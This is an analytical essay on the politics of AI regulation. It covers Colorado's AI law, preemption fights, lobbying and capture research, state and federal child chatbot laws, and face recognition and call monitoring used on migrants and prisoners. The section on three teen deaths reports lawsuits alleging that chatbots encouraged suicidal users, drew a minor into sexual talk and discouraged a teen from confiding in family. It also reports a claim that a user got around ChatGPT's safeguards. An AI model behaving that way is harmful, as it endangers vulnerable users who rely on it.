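Industry groups mainly complained that the ban on algorithmic discrimination was too vague to follow, according to MultiState's *Colorado Moves to Scale Back Landmark AI Law Amid Industry Pushback*. They wanted to rely on existing discrimination law instead. They also argued that the paperwork would burden small companies most and that a developer should not be held responsible for how a customer uses its product. The vagueness objection has some merit, because many definitions of fairness are incompatible with each other.

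The federal government objected to the 2024 act on constitutional grounds. The Justice Department argued that because the act covered unintended differences in results between groups, the act pushed companies to take race and sex into account. The act also exempted systems meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which the department regarded as permission to discriminate. A company can test for unequal results without adjusting anybody's score, but the law is unsettled on how it should respond if it finds them.

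Oduro replies that business groups have warned of stifled innovation against nearly every AI bill, including bills about catastrophic harm, so the warning is little evidence against this one. Javier Mabrey, a Democratic state representative, voted for the replacement but objected that even companies sometimes do not know how these "black boxes" work. He wants consumers to be able to sue. His point also weakens the case for relying on existing law, because somebody must detect discrimination before a court can deal with it. The legislature could have answered the vagueness complaint by naming the tests that companies must run. Instead it removed the duty to check, which also eliminated the compliance costs.

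EPIC, a privacy campaign group, regrets the loss of these safeguards in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, a coalition of labour and consumer groups, called the new law a good first step, and its spokesperson, a union official, welcomed a path to holding developers accountable. Rodriguez said that "everybody lost and everybody won." As Peltzman would have predicted, consumer groups had not lost completely.

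The lobbying then moved to the attorney general's draft rules, one of which presumes that software influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output and the outcome matched. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objects that the presumption would cover a manager who independently reaches the same conclusion as the program. That could well happen, but an employer can easily claim that a manager decided independently, and an applicant would struggle to disprove it. Without the presumption, employers will find it easier to conclude that they owe applicants no explanation.

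The Chamber also asked for duties to start at least twelve months after the final rules appear, or for a grace period or staged start dates. A full extra year would postpone the duties until about the end of 2027, more than three and a half years after Polis signed the original law. Banks and technology companies also asked for more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC and two other consumer groups said at the same October hearing that many of the draft rules would still let deployers avoid responsibility.

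### Artists and record companies

Musicians and actors are also harmed by AI, but they already belonged to unions and professional associations, and record companies share some of their interests. Tennessee's ELVIS Act passed both chambers in March 2024 with no votes against it, and the governor signed it. The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents the large record companies, had supported it. In September 2024, California adopted two laws that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had sponsored. One restricts contracts that let a studio replace a performer with a digital copy, and the other protects dead performers from unauthorised copies.

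These laws needed little of the public attention that helped pass laws against sexual deepfakes, partly because the harm is easy to show. A fan can hear that a recording imitates a famous singer. Music is also a major industry in Tennessee, and legislators there wanted to be seen protecting it. A call centre worker whose employer trains a program on her conversations has a comparable grievance but no record company to lobby for her.

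Copyright also lets rights holders act without a new law. In June 2024 the major record companies sued Suno and Udio, two firms whose programs generate songs, and sought up to $150,000 for each recording copied. By the end of 2025 Universal had settled with Udio, and Warner had settled with both firms, on terms that included licences for new services. Each record company owned thousands of recordings and could expect to recover its legal costs. Artists may not share these gains equally, since their contracts with the companies determine how much of the licence money they receive.

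In December 2024 the British government proposed letting developers train AI on copyright works unless the owners opted out. Musicians including Paul McCartney and Elton John campaigned against the proposal, and the House of Lords repeatedly amended a data bill to make developers disclose which works they had used. The government passed the bill in June 2025 without that requirement, but by March 2026 it had stopped calling the opt-out its preferred policy. The creators were organised and famous, but they faced a government that wanted AI investment, and they gained no new right.

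### Preemption

Companies that operate nationally prefer one federal rule to fifty state ones. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The ban would have blocked many rules at once, but it gave everyone who had won one of those rules, or hoped to, a reason to oppose it.

According to EPIC, opponents of the ban included 40 attorneys general (Colorado's among them), hundreds of state legislators and hundreds of public-interest organisations. Musicians, children's safety campaigners and 17 Republican governors also opposed it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter ban with exemptions for child safety and for laws like the ELVIS Act, then abandoned the deal because she thought the exemptions were too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment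 to remove the ban.

State officials had a concentrated interest in the outcome because the ban would have taken away their powers. They also had staff, legal expertise and direct access to senators. People exposed to biased hiring software benefited from this coalition without having to build it. Without allies they would probably have lost, and supporters of preemption have since tried to separate them from those allies.

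After an attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill failed in December 2025, Trump signed his executive order. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but this one directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court, threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money, and asked officials to draft a preemption law for Congress. The draft was not to override otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centers or the state's own use of AI. These exemptions give parents' groups and many local opponents of data centers less reason to fight preemption. The order gave no such protection to laws against algorithmic discrimination and cited Colorado's as an example of a bad one.

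The legislative proposals of 2026 continued the pattern. In March the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws it considered burdensome, protect children, and create a federal right against unauthorised copies of a person's voice or likeness. A discussion draft from Blackburn combined preemption with rules on child protection and on voice and likeness. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July that another federal proposal named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which Colorado had repealed two months earlier.

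### Campaign money

The AI industry also prepared to spend heavily on the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates), began in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Meta set up its own super PACs. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In Grossman and Helpman's model, contributions from opposing groups partly cancel out, so a divided industry has less influence than its total spending suggests.

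Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who had criticized cryptocurrency. Its advertisements were mostly about other subjects, and Brown lost. Two years later he won Ohio's other Senate seat while campaigning against data centers, and the industry lost nearly all the local votes on them.

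Those results do not measure what the AI money achieved. Voters also considered other issues, and super PACs often back likely winners, which inflates their records. Money probably matters least in contests like Ohio's, where voters already had opinions about data centers. It may matter more before anyone votes. A state legislator who saw what happened to Brown in 2024 may decide not to sponsor a bill that would attract similar spending, and that decision would not appear in any election result.

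### Who brings evidence to regulators

Lobbyists also influence what officials know. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a way companies influence the government, 13 named advocacy, and nine named information management. These are well-informed opinions about a largely private process, and the experts may have noticed the same few conspicuous cases.

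In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to catalogue such influence more systematically. Capture here means that an industry bends regulation to its own interest at the public's expense. They listed 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, retaliation and officials who move into company jobs, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape.

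The total is weak evidence of how common capture is, and Birhane and colleagues state that they did not set out to measure this. They drew 25 of the 100 articles from a collection their own group had gathered because it concerned capture. The other 75 came from Reuters, mostly around three international AI summits. Their list of mechanisms is also very broad. It includes exaggerated claims about a product and officials repeating industry arguments, though an official may simply agree with them. Two people read each article, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion. The list is useful for recognising possible capture, but the figure of 249 is not a sound measure of corporate power.

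Only 3 percent of the Reuters articles mentioned lobbying as a mechanism, compared with 40 percent of the group's own collection. Reporters may rarely see lobbying, or the summits may have drawn their attention to other things.

American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they adopt a rule, and some scholars suspect that companies overwhelm officials with technical material. To test this, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and used a language model to extract the sources each one cited.

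Businesses sent the most comments, 709, but cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. For comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Compared with businesses, universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate, and trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate. A company can therefore send a short, informal comment and leave the legal argument to its association. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through an information advantage.

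The number of citations does not measure influence, though. Other research they review finds that agencies respond disproportionately to well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, and companies can also make their case in private meetings or at congressional hearings. Agencies often cite a comment to explain why they rejected it. One study of 854 federal rules found that about two thirds of such citations came with no change to the binding text.

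The final collection also leaves out most of what ordinary people sent. Tran and colleagues began with 13,698 comments and removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, four fifths of them from individuals. They excluded mass campaigns, in which many people submit the same text, because earlier research found that these have little measurable effect on final rules. People with a small stake usually take part by sending a short or copied letter because, by Olson's logic, they have no reason to spend a week on a longer one.

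## Children, who depend on other people's votes

About 73 million Americans are under 18, which makes children by far the largest group in the country without a vote. AI laws still give children better protection than most adults get, because so many voters will act on a child's behalf.

Suppose that 250,000 of the invented state's 1 million active voters have a child at home. If 2 percent of these parents and 0.2 percent of the other voters would switch their vote over children's safety, that is 6,500 votes. The 100,000 people near the proposed data center, most of whom can vote for themselves, accounted for 4,000 votes.

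Children also escape blame. The Colorado Sun mentions a lawsuit in which a Colorado man's mother claims that ChatGPT coached him towards suicide. Most state chatbot laws would give him less protection than a teenager in the same conversation. One principled reason is that adults are allowed to take risks that children are not. But people also tend to think an adult should have known better, which few would think of a 13-year-old.

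Politicians of both parties can protect children without abandoning their usual positions. Republicans can defend parents' authority, while Democrats can attack large technology companies. Even President Trump's order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety.

### Three deaths and the lawsuits

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023, less than three months after joining Character.AI. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, had not known about the chatbots. Colorado Newsline's *Parents say Colorado chatbot bill wouldn’t do enough to protect kids* recounts Montoya's testimony that the chatbots drew her daughter into sexual conversations, and that Juliana told one of them 52 times that she wanted to take her life but it never referred her to help. The family sued in 2025, almost two years after her death.

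Sewell Setzer died three months after Juliana, but his mother sued within eight months, so his case became the better known. Court documents allege that a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character encouraged him after he confided his suicidal thoughts, according to the ABA Journal. The timing matters because parents can act on a child's behalf only against harms they discover.

Adam Raine was 16 when he died in California in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from talking to his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he got around its safeguards. ChatGPT is a general assistant that OpenAI does not sell as a companion, so a law that covers only companion chatbots may not apply to a case like his.

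In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss Garcia's lawsuit, which encouraged other families to sue. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle it in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. At about the same time, Kentucky's attorney general brought the first lawsuit by a state against Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. By September 2026 NPR had counted at least 75 lawsuits over harm from chatbots. By then Character.AI and Meta had barred minors from their character chatbots, before most of the state laws took effect.

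Garcia also supported California's bill, and in September 2025 she and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Bereaved parents are very effective proxies for their children because they know the details, can sue in their own right and are plainly not acting for personal gain.

In a 2025 test by the campaign groups ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, testers posing as minors talked to Character.AI's bots for 50 hours and had a harmful interaction about every five minutes. The testers were looking for harm, so the test cannot show how often an ordinary child encounters it.

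### What the state laws require

New York passed the first law on companion chatbots in May 2025, as part of its state budget. California followed in October with a law that also requires operators to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine, as MLex reported. On the same day, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably cause certain harms. He feared that it would amount to a ban.

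*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws aimed at companion chatbots that twelve states now have. California then added to its law in September 2026 through SB 1119, known as Adam's Law (Tobey et al., 2026).

| Duty on the operator | States |
|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to AI | All 12 |
| Detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer users to crisis services | All 12 |
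| Take extra precautions with minors, such as blocking sexual content and manipulative design | All except New York and Rhode Island |
| Estimate users' ages by commercially reasonable methods | Colorado; Georgia, where the risk of sexual content justifies it |
| Withhold a chatbot from minors if it is foreseeably capable of listed harms | Connecticut |
| Verify age, assess risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits | California |

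Connecticut's rule closely resembles the one Newsom vetoed. It is much stricter than a duty to take "reasonable measures", because an operator that took precautions would still break the law if it offered minors a chatbot capable of the listed harms.

The laws hold the operator responsible, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to the public, regardless of who built the underlying model (IAPP's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*). Only those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027, so it is too early to know whether the laws prevent deaths.

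Enforcement often falls to the state attorney general, though California also lets injured people sue. In September 2026 Pennsylvania's House voted 133 to 70 for a chatbot safety bill that would allow fines of up to $100,000 a day for each violation, but only the attorney general could enforce it. Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026) quotes a supporter's figure that 72 percent of teenagers use AI companions. This matches a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, which counted anyone who had tried one even once.

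### Who writes the definitions

The deaths made it hard for legislators to do nothing, but few voters followed how each bill defined a chatbot or a minor. Much of the drafting therefore resembled the quiet politics that Culpepper described, even though the issue was prominent. NPR reported that industry helped draft many of the state bills and that some of the enacted laws exempt most popular chatbots.

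Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compares bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska with a law that Oregon had just passed. All six followed Oregon's structure but made similar changes. Five exempted chatbots inside another service, which could leave out products from Meta and Google. The bills restricted lawsuits by victims, and the most restrictive left all enforcement to the attorney general. They also limited when an operator had to treat a user as a child. Arizona's extra protections, for example, covered only minors who held an account.

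Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the Hawaii bill at a public hearing. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, says that lobbyists give legislators complete bills and use other groups to make support look local. The shared wording points to some coordination, though legislators often copy one another's bills. Google did not answer Transformer's questions. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry association whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill. He said Google negotiates each provision separately and asks for the same things everywhere.

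Sean Camacho, a Democratic sponsor of Colorado's bill, said he had consulted technology companies to find rules they could reasonably implement (KSJD's *AI chatbots operating in Colorado would have to take steps to protect* (2026)). This is defensible because operators know what their systems can detect, and rules they cannot follow would not protect anyone. Campaigners also draft bills, such as EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), which treats chatbots as products and which dozens of local groups could take to their own legislators. When Camacho's bill appeared, no organisation had registered to lobby against it, which is unusual for a bill meant to restrain a rich industry.

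Montoya opposed the bill most strongly. "No bill is better than this bill," she told a House committee, because it would give parents false assurance that their children were safe. On the day she testified, the committee replaced "minor users" with "minor account holders", which opponents said would deny protection to children who borrowed an adult's account or lied about their age. The committee then advanced the bill by 10 votes to 3. Javier Mabrey, another sponsor, promised to keep improving it but suggested that Governor Polis might veto anything stronger.

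The bill did become stronger in some ways. Kyle Mullica, the senator for Montoya's district, cited Juliana's death when he proposed requiring chatbots to shut down sexually explicit conversations, and the Senate agreed. But the Senate rejected an amendment that would have addressed Montoya's objection to the phrase "technically feasible", which she thought would let companies excuse themselves. Miami Herald's *Colorado Senate approves bill regulating AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the bill by 24 votes to 11 and that Montoya asked Polis to veto it. The bill became law anyway, with a duty to estimate users' ages that partly addresses the complaint about account holders.

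Montoya and the sponsors both spoke for Colorado's children, who could not choose between them. Legislators who want credit for protecting children may accept a weak law, while a parent who has lost a child has good reason to prefer no law to a weak one. More of the detail now depends on the state attorney general, who published draft Chatbot Safety Rules in August and invited comments until late October (Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026)).

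### Congress and the problem of age

Several federal bills were still pending in late 2026.

| Bill | Main provisions on children and AI | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Bans AI companions for minors, requires chatbots to verify age, and creates criminal penalties | Senate Judiciary Committee, 22–0, April |
| KIDS Act | Requires parental controls, including for chatbots | House, 267–117, June |
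| CHATBOT Act | Requires parental consent for minors' accounts, the strictest settings by default, and notice to a parent when a linked child is suicidal | Senate Commerce Committee, August |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Bans advertising to minors through chatbots and limits how long companies keep children's conversations in memory | Senate Commerce Committee, August |

Hawley shared testimonials from victims' families before the vote on his GUARD Act, according to Medill, a student news service at Northwestern University. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) describes bereaved parents also holding up photographs of their children at the August session. Members there removed individuals' right to sue from the Youth AI Privacy Act, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). As in Colorado, nearly everyone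 supported the children's cause, but support for the means of enforcing it was not as broad.

The two chambers disagree over how much to demand of online platforms. The House wants "reasonable policies" against certain harms, while the Senate committee's Kids Online Safety Act would impose a duty of care, a broader obligation to prevent harm. An earlier version of that act passed the Senate overwhelmingly but stalled in the House. *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (2026), a news report on Representative Ted Lieu's website, called the prospects of agreement this year dim. Parents' groups may also have to decide whether to accept a trade, because in June the White House was negotiating a package that would combine child safety bills with a three-year block on state AI laws (The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*). The package would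 give children federal protection, but it could remove state rules that protect people from biased software.

Civil liberties groups object to the bills' effects on privacy and family life. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) quotes Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who argues that the KIDS Act would lead to age checks without explicitly requiring them. He argues that companies would have to find out which users are teenagers to avoid liability, and he expects them to ask for passports and driver's licences or to estimate age from faces and online activity. Jason Ortitay, a Republican legislator in Pennsylvania, similarly said his state's bill would require companies to collect more information on everyone.

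He is right that a company cannot treat children differently without some idea of who is a child. Montoya's side is equally right that a rule that applies only when a company knows a user's age rewards the company for not finding out. The duties that all 12 states impose avoid this dilemma, because a chatbot can tell every user that it is a machine and refer anyone who is suicidal to help without knowing the user's age. These duties protect adults too. Age checks are hard to avoid only for rules such as a ban on companion chatbots for minors.

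*The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) also objects to the bill's "one-size-fits-all mandate" on how teenagers use AI. The sponsors, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Brian Schatz, reply that the bill puts parents, rather than large technology companies, in charge (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*). Their reply has some force, since without a law the company chooses the default settings and most families never change them. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for a think tank partly funded by technology companies, takes a middle position. It opposes age verification and blanket bans but supports parental controls.

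Parental oversight suits a 10-year-old better than a 17-year-old. It also assumes that parents will act in the child's interests. Telling a mother that her son is suicidal could save his life, but a teenager whose father abuses her may stop asking for help if she thinks he will be told.

### Children without a proxy

The same assumption fails in child protection, where the parent is often the person under suspicion. Since 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a program to help staff decide which reports of neglect to investigate. The program uses county records to give each family a score from 1 to 20, based on how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years. It has more records on families who rely on public services than on families who pay for private help.

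In 2022 the Associated Press reported on research at Carnegie Mellon University into how the tool treated Black children. If the tool had made the decisions alone, the county would have investigated about two thirds of the Black children reported to it, compared with about half of the others. Staff disagreed with the tool about a third of the time, which narrowed the gap. County officials called the research hypothetical and said staff can always overrule the score. Oregon stopped using a similar tool soon after the report, so news coverage can help these children even when no legislature acts.

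It rarely does, partly because confidentiality rules keep their records from reporters. A parent who complains also risks looking as if they have something to hide. A child who dies after officials ignore a warning becomes national news, while a child whom officials needlessly take from her family usually does not. An agency that fears headlines will therefore worry more about missing a case than about investigating too many families.

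Foster children are in an even weaker position. State agencies are responsible for more than 300,000 of them, and if an agency uses software to assess them or choose their placements, it is both their guardian and the software's user. A court may appoint someone to represent a child, but that person argues individual cases and seldom lobbies for laws. Foster children can campaign once they grow up, but any new rule would then come too late to protect them in care.

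Children outside the United States may have parents who care just as much about their safety but cannot vote in American elections. American state laws protect users within the state, even though the same chatbots are available almost everywhere. Some governments act on their own. In February 2023, a year before Sewell Setzer's death, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion chatbot Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risk to minors. A child in a country without such a regulator depends on an American company choosing to apply its safeguards worldwide.

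### Votes at 16 and votes for parents

Children would depend less on other people's votes if some of them could vote themselves. Austria lowered its national voting age to 16 in 2007, and Scotland did the same for its 2014 independence referendum and later for its own parliament. In July 2025 the British government announced that it would lower the age to 16 for UK-wide elections too.

Markus Wagner, David Johann and Sylvia Kritzinger surveyed young Austrians to test a common objection to lowering the voting age to 16, that people that young know too little or will not bother to vote. Their study, *Voting at 16* (2012), found that under-18s were somewhat less inclined to vote than older people, but differences in knowledge or interest did not explain the gap. Their choices matched their political views about as well as older voters' choices did. Official records from local elections in Vienna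 and Krems showed that 16- and 17-year-olds turned out at higher rates than people aged 18 to 20. In 2023, Jan Eichhorn and Christine Huebner found that Scots who could first vote at 16 or 17 were still voting at higher rates in their early twenties than those who had to wait until 18. Being at home and at school when they first vote may help young people form the habit.

It is much less certain whether governments then treat teenagers better. The nearest good evidence comes from American states that let people register to vote before they turn 18. Graziella Bertocchi and colleagues reported in 2020 that these laws raised turnout among the young and moved state spending towards higher education. A 1 percent rise in youth turnout led to a 0.77 percent rise in that spending. This fits what happened when other groups gained effective votes. But these voters were already adults and they gained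 money, so the finding is weak evidence on whether 16-year-olds could win rules on chatbots.

Of the three teenagers, only Adam Raine would have been old enough to vote under such a reform. Votes at 16 might also lead to different laws rather than more laws. Sixteen-year-olds could press objections to age checks and parental oversight that legislators can now ignore, and some would probably vote against protections their parents want. That is a reason to consult them even where they cannot vote.

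Younger children would need somebody else to vote for them. In 1986 the demographer Paul Demeny proposed that parents vote on behalf of their children, which would give families more political weight in ageing societies. Members of the German parliament proposed versions of the idea in 2003 and 2008, but none passed, and no country uses it today. Children make up more than a fifth of the American population, so adopting it in the United States would greatly change the electorate.

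Some evidence suggests that children would gain. Miller found that child deaths fell after American women won the vote. In 1997 the economist James Poterba reported that American states with more older residents spent less on each schoolchild, especially where the old and the young belonged to different racial groups. Both findings indicate that the mix of voters affects how much governments do for children.

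Parents already have a great deal of influence over chatbot laws, so giving them extra votes on their children's behalf would strengthen the proxies who need it least. Nobody could check whether a parent cast a child's vote in the child's interest. Under most versions of the proposal, a child whose parents are not citizens would gain nothing, and a foster child's vote would go either to parents whom a court has judged unfit to raise her or to the agency that runs the software.

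## Migrants, prisoners and welfare claimants

Children cannot vote, but politicians who protect them win votes from other people. Politicians may lose votes if they protect prisoners or people in the country illegally. Schneider and Ingram (1993) offer a theory of why in *Social Construction of Target Populations*. They argue that elected officials consider both how much power a group has and whether the public thinks well of it, which gives four kinds of group.

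| Group | Power | Reputation | Examples from 1993 | What the theory expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | Strong | Good | Business, veterans, older people | More benefits than the policy's goal requires, and light regulation |
| Contenders | Strong | Bad | The rich, big unions | Quiet benefits, and burdens that look heavier than they are |
| Dependents | Weak | Good | Children, mothers, disabled people | Expressions of concern, with little money |
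| Deviants | Weak | Bad | Criminals, drug addicts, gangs | More punishment than is useful, and little help |

The labels describe how the public sees these people, and Schneider and Ingram do not endorse them.

In the formula for political weight, a bad reputation makes c negative, because some people outside the group will vote against a politician who helps it. Suppose 100,000 people in the invented state claim a benefit, 70 percent of them can vote, 40 percent of those do, and 5 percent of those voters would switch over unfair fraud checks. A candidate who opposes the checks could then gain 1,400 votes, but she would lose 3,000 if 0.3 percent of the 1 million other voters punished her for being soft on fraud. Both candidates would therefore do better to promise tougher checks, even if they are unfair.

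Schneider and Ingram also expect people whom the government treats as suspects to avoid contact with it, and to vote and organise less. Officials can split a group into deserving and undeserving members, as immigration law does when it separates refugees and skilled workers from people who entered illegally.

The theory has a serious weakness, which the political scientist Robert Lieberman called circularity in *Social Construction (Continued)*, his published exchange with Ingram and Schneider. If the only evidence that the public dislikes a group is that the government treats it harshly, dislike cannot explain the treatment. Schneider and Ingram replied that policies and reputations shape each other, which is plausible but makes the theory harder to test. A fair test has to measure reputation separately, for example with surveys. Schneider and Ingram placed groups by guessing how a typical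 politician might see them. Pierce, Siddiki and colleagues, in *Social Construction and Policy Design*, counted 111 published applications of the theory by 2013, but this wide use does not show that the theory is correct.

For AI, the theory predicts that governments will use their most intrusive systems on people in the bottom row and exempt those systems from rules that apply elsewhere. It also predicts that relief will come mostly from judges, since Schneider and Ingram observe that such groups have made much of their progress through the courts.

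### Borders and face scans

On paper, the EU's AI Act protects migrants better than any American law does. It classes software that assesses asylum claims, visa applications or the risk a traveller poses as high-risk, as it does hiring software. But it relaxes the rules for the agencies that use such software. Most high-risk systems go into a public register, but police, migration and border systems go into a closed section that only the European Commission and some national regulators can read. Two people must normally confirm a face match before anyone acts on it, but governments may waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate. The act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but allows it, as a high-risk use, in border guards' interviews. It does not apply to national security.

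Migrants also have to wait longer for protection. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules on AI used in migration, along with those on hiring software, until December 2027. The 2024 act had already allowed until the end of 2030 to bring existing AI components into line in the EU's large migration databases, which hold data such as asylum seekers' fingerprints and visa records.

Governments have a reason for the secrecy, since a smuggler who knew how a system scored travellers could avoid a high score. Regulators can still inspect the closed register, but lawyers and charities acting for asylum seekers cannot, so the exemption withholds information from the people who would use it on asylum seekers' behalf.

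Congress has passed no law that specifically limits how American immigration officers use face recognition. In about June 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) introduced Mobile Fortify, a phone app for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Border Patrol. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches government databases for a match. Those databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). EPIC (2025), which led a coalition that asked for the scans to stop, noted that people cannot opt out and that the department keeps the images, including those of citizens, for 15 years.

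Illinois and Chicago say in a lawsuit that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times by January 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. They also say that by February 2025 the department had rescinded a 2023 directive that required bias testing of face recognition and oversight by privacy and civil rights offices. Because the directive was an internal policy, the department could withdraw it without a vote in Congress.

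Local police are now getting a similar tool. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports on a DHS document that describes it. The app compares a face with more than 250 million records, then shows the officer an instruction either not to detain the person or to contact ICE with a reference code, according to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026). About 1,300 police agencies belong to the programme that lets local officers make immigration arrests.

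ICE has detained people whom the technology wrongly identified, Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project told NPR. An error rate of one in 200 would mean 500 wrong matches in the first 100,000 scans, but DHS has published no figures that would show the actual rate. A wrong match is hard to contest on the street. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials told him that a match was a "definitive" finding and could outweigh a birth certificate, according to Common Dreams. DHS says its methods are constitutional and help it investigate crime.

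Migrants' advocates say facial recognition harms some migrants more than others. In *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) describe the use of Mobile Fortify in Minnesota, where a federal operation early that year led to an estimated 4,000 arrests. They argue that the tool's racial effects often escape scrutiny.

Politicians who oppose the scans mostly talk about citizens. "Americans have a right to walk through public spaces without being surveilled," Senator Edward Markey told NPR (2025), after he and other senators had asked ICE to stop using the app. All three encounters that Biometric Update recounts from the Illinois complaint involve people who said they were citizens. Agents handcuffed one, Jesus Gutierrez, and put him in an unmarked car before a scan confirmed his citizenship. Another was a teenager stopped near a high school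 in Aurora. *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* (Rivera, Markoff and colleagues, 2026) reported that state legislators objected to such scans of children.

The theory predicts this, since citizens and schoolchildren are better-liked victims than a man whom the app correctly identifies as undocumented. He may still benefit, because an officer cannot know who is a citizen before the scan. A rule strong enough to protect citizens would therefore protect nearly everyone. Asylum seekers whose claims a program assesses do not benefit in this way, because citizens never go through that process.

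The courts have so far done little. The Illinois judge had granted no relief by 1 November 2026, nearly ten months after the suit began (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*). In March a federal judge in Maine refused to issue an emergency order against collecting protesters' data because the evidence was too thin at that stage (Bloomberg Law, *Maine Protestors Lose Bid for Order Limiting ICE Data Collection*, 2026). An Oregon judge did issue a preliminary injunction in a case where officers testified about a face recognition tool and an app that maps possible targets (Biometric Update, *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*), but that case was about arrests without warrants, which courts have long judged.

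### Prison calls and risk scores

Only two American states, Maine and Vermont, let everyone in prison vote. Most people in local jails have not been convicted of the charge that put them there. Many could legally vote, but few manage to get a ballot.

Prisons have recorded phone calls for decades, but nobody had time to listen to most of them. Software removes that limit. In 2017 LeoTech began selling Verus, which transcribes calls and flags keywords for staff, according to The Marshall Project (2025). At least three states used it during the pandemic to look for mentions of coronavirus. The two largest prison phone companies, Securus and Global Tel Link, have since made AI monitoring a default part of their service. Securus trained one model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons and is testing a broader one at places it will not name, according to Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model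 from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*.

Monitoring has uncovered crimes. ABA Journal's *Prisons and jails use artificial intelligence to monitor inmate phone calls* reports that a prisoner threatened in one call to kill the judge and prosecutor in his case, and that another call led police in Alabama to a sex trafficking victim. The article puts the cost at $500,000 to $600,000 a year for a prison of 1,000 people. LeoTech supplied the transcript of the threat, and a few successes do not show how many harmless calls the software flags. Context notes that American courts have given prisons wide scope to monitor calls for safety, and prisons tell people that they are listening.

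Prisoners often phone a mother or wife, who can vote. In the early 2000s Martha Wright-Reed, a grandmother in Washington, began campaigning against the price of calls to her grandson in prison, and in 2022 Congress passed a law named after her that let the Federal Communications Commission cap prices more widely. The commission's 2024 rules lowered the caps and stopped companies from charging callers for most surveillance. In October 2025 it voted to raise the caps and let companies pass on monitoring costs, so families may now pay for the software that monitors their calls. Prisoners' relatives won the law, but the companies were better placed to influence a technical rule that few voters followed.

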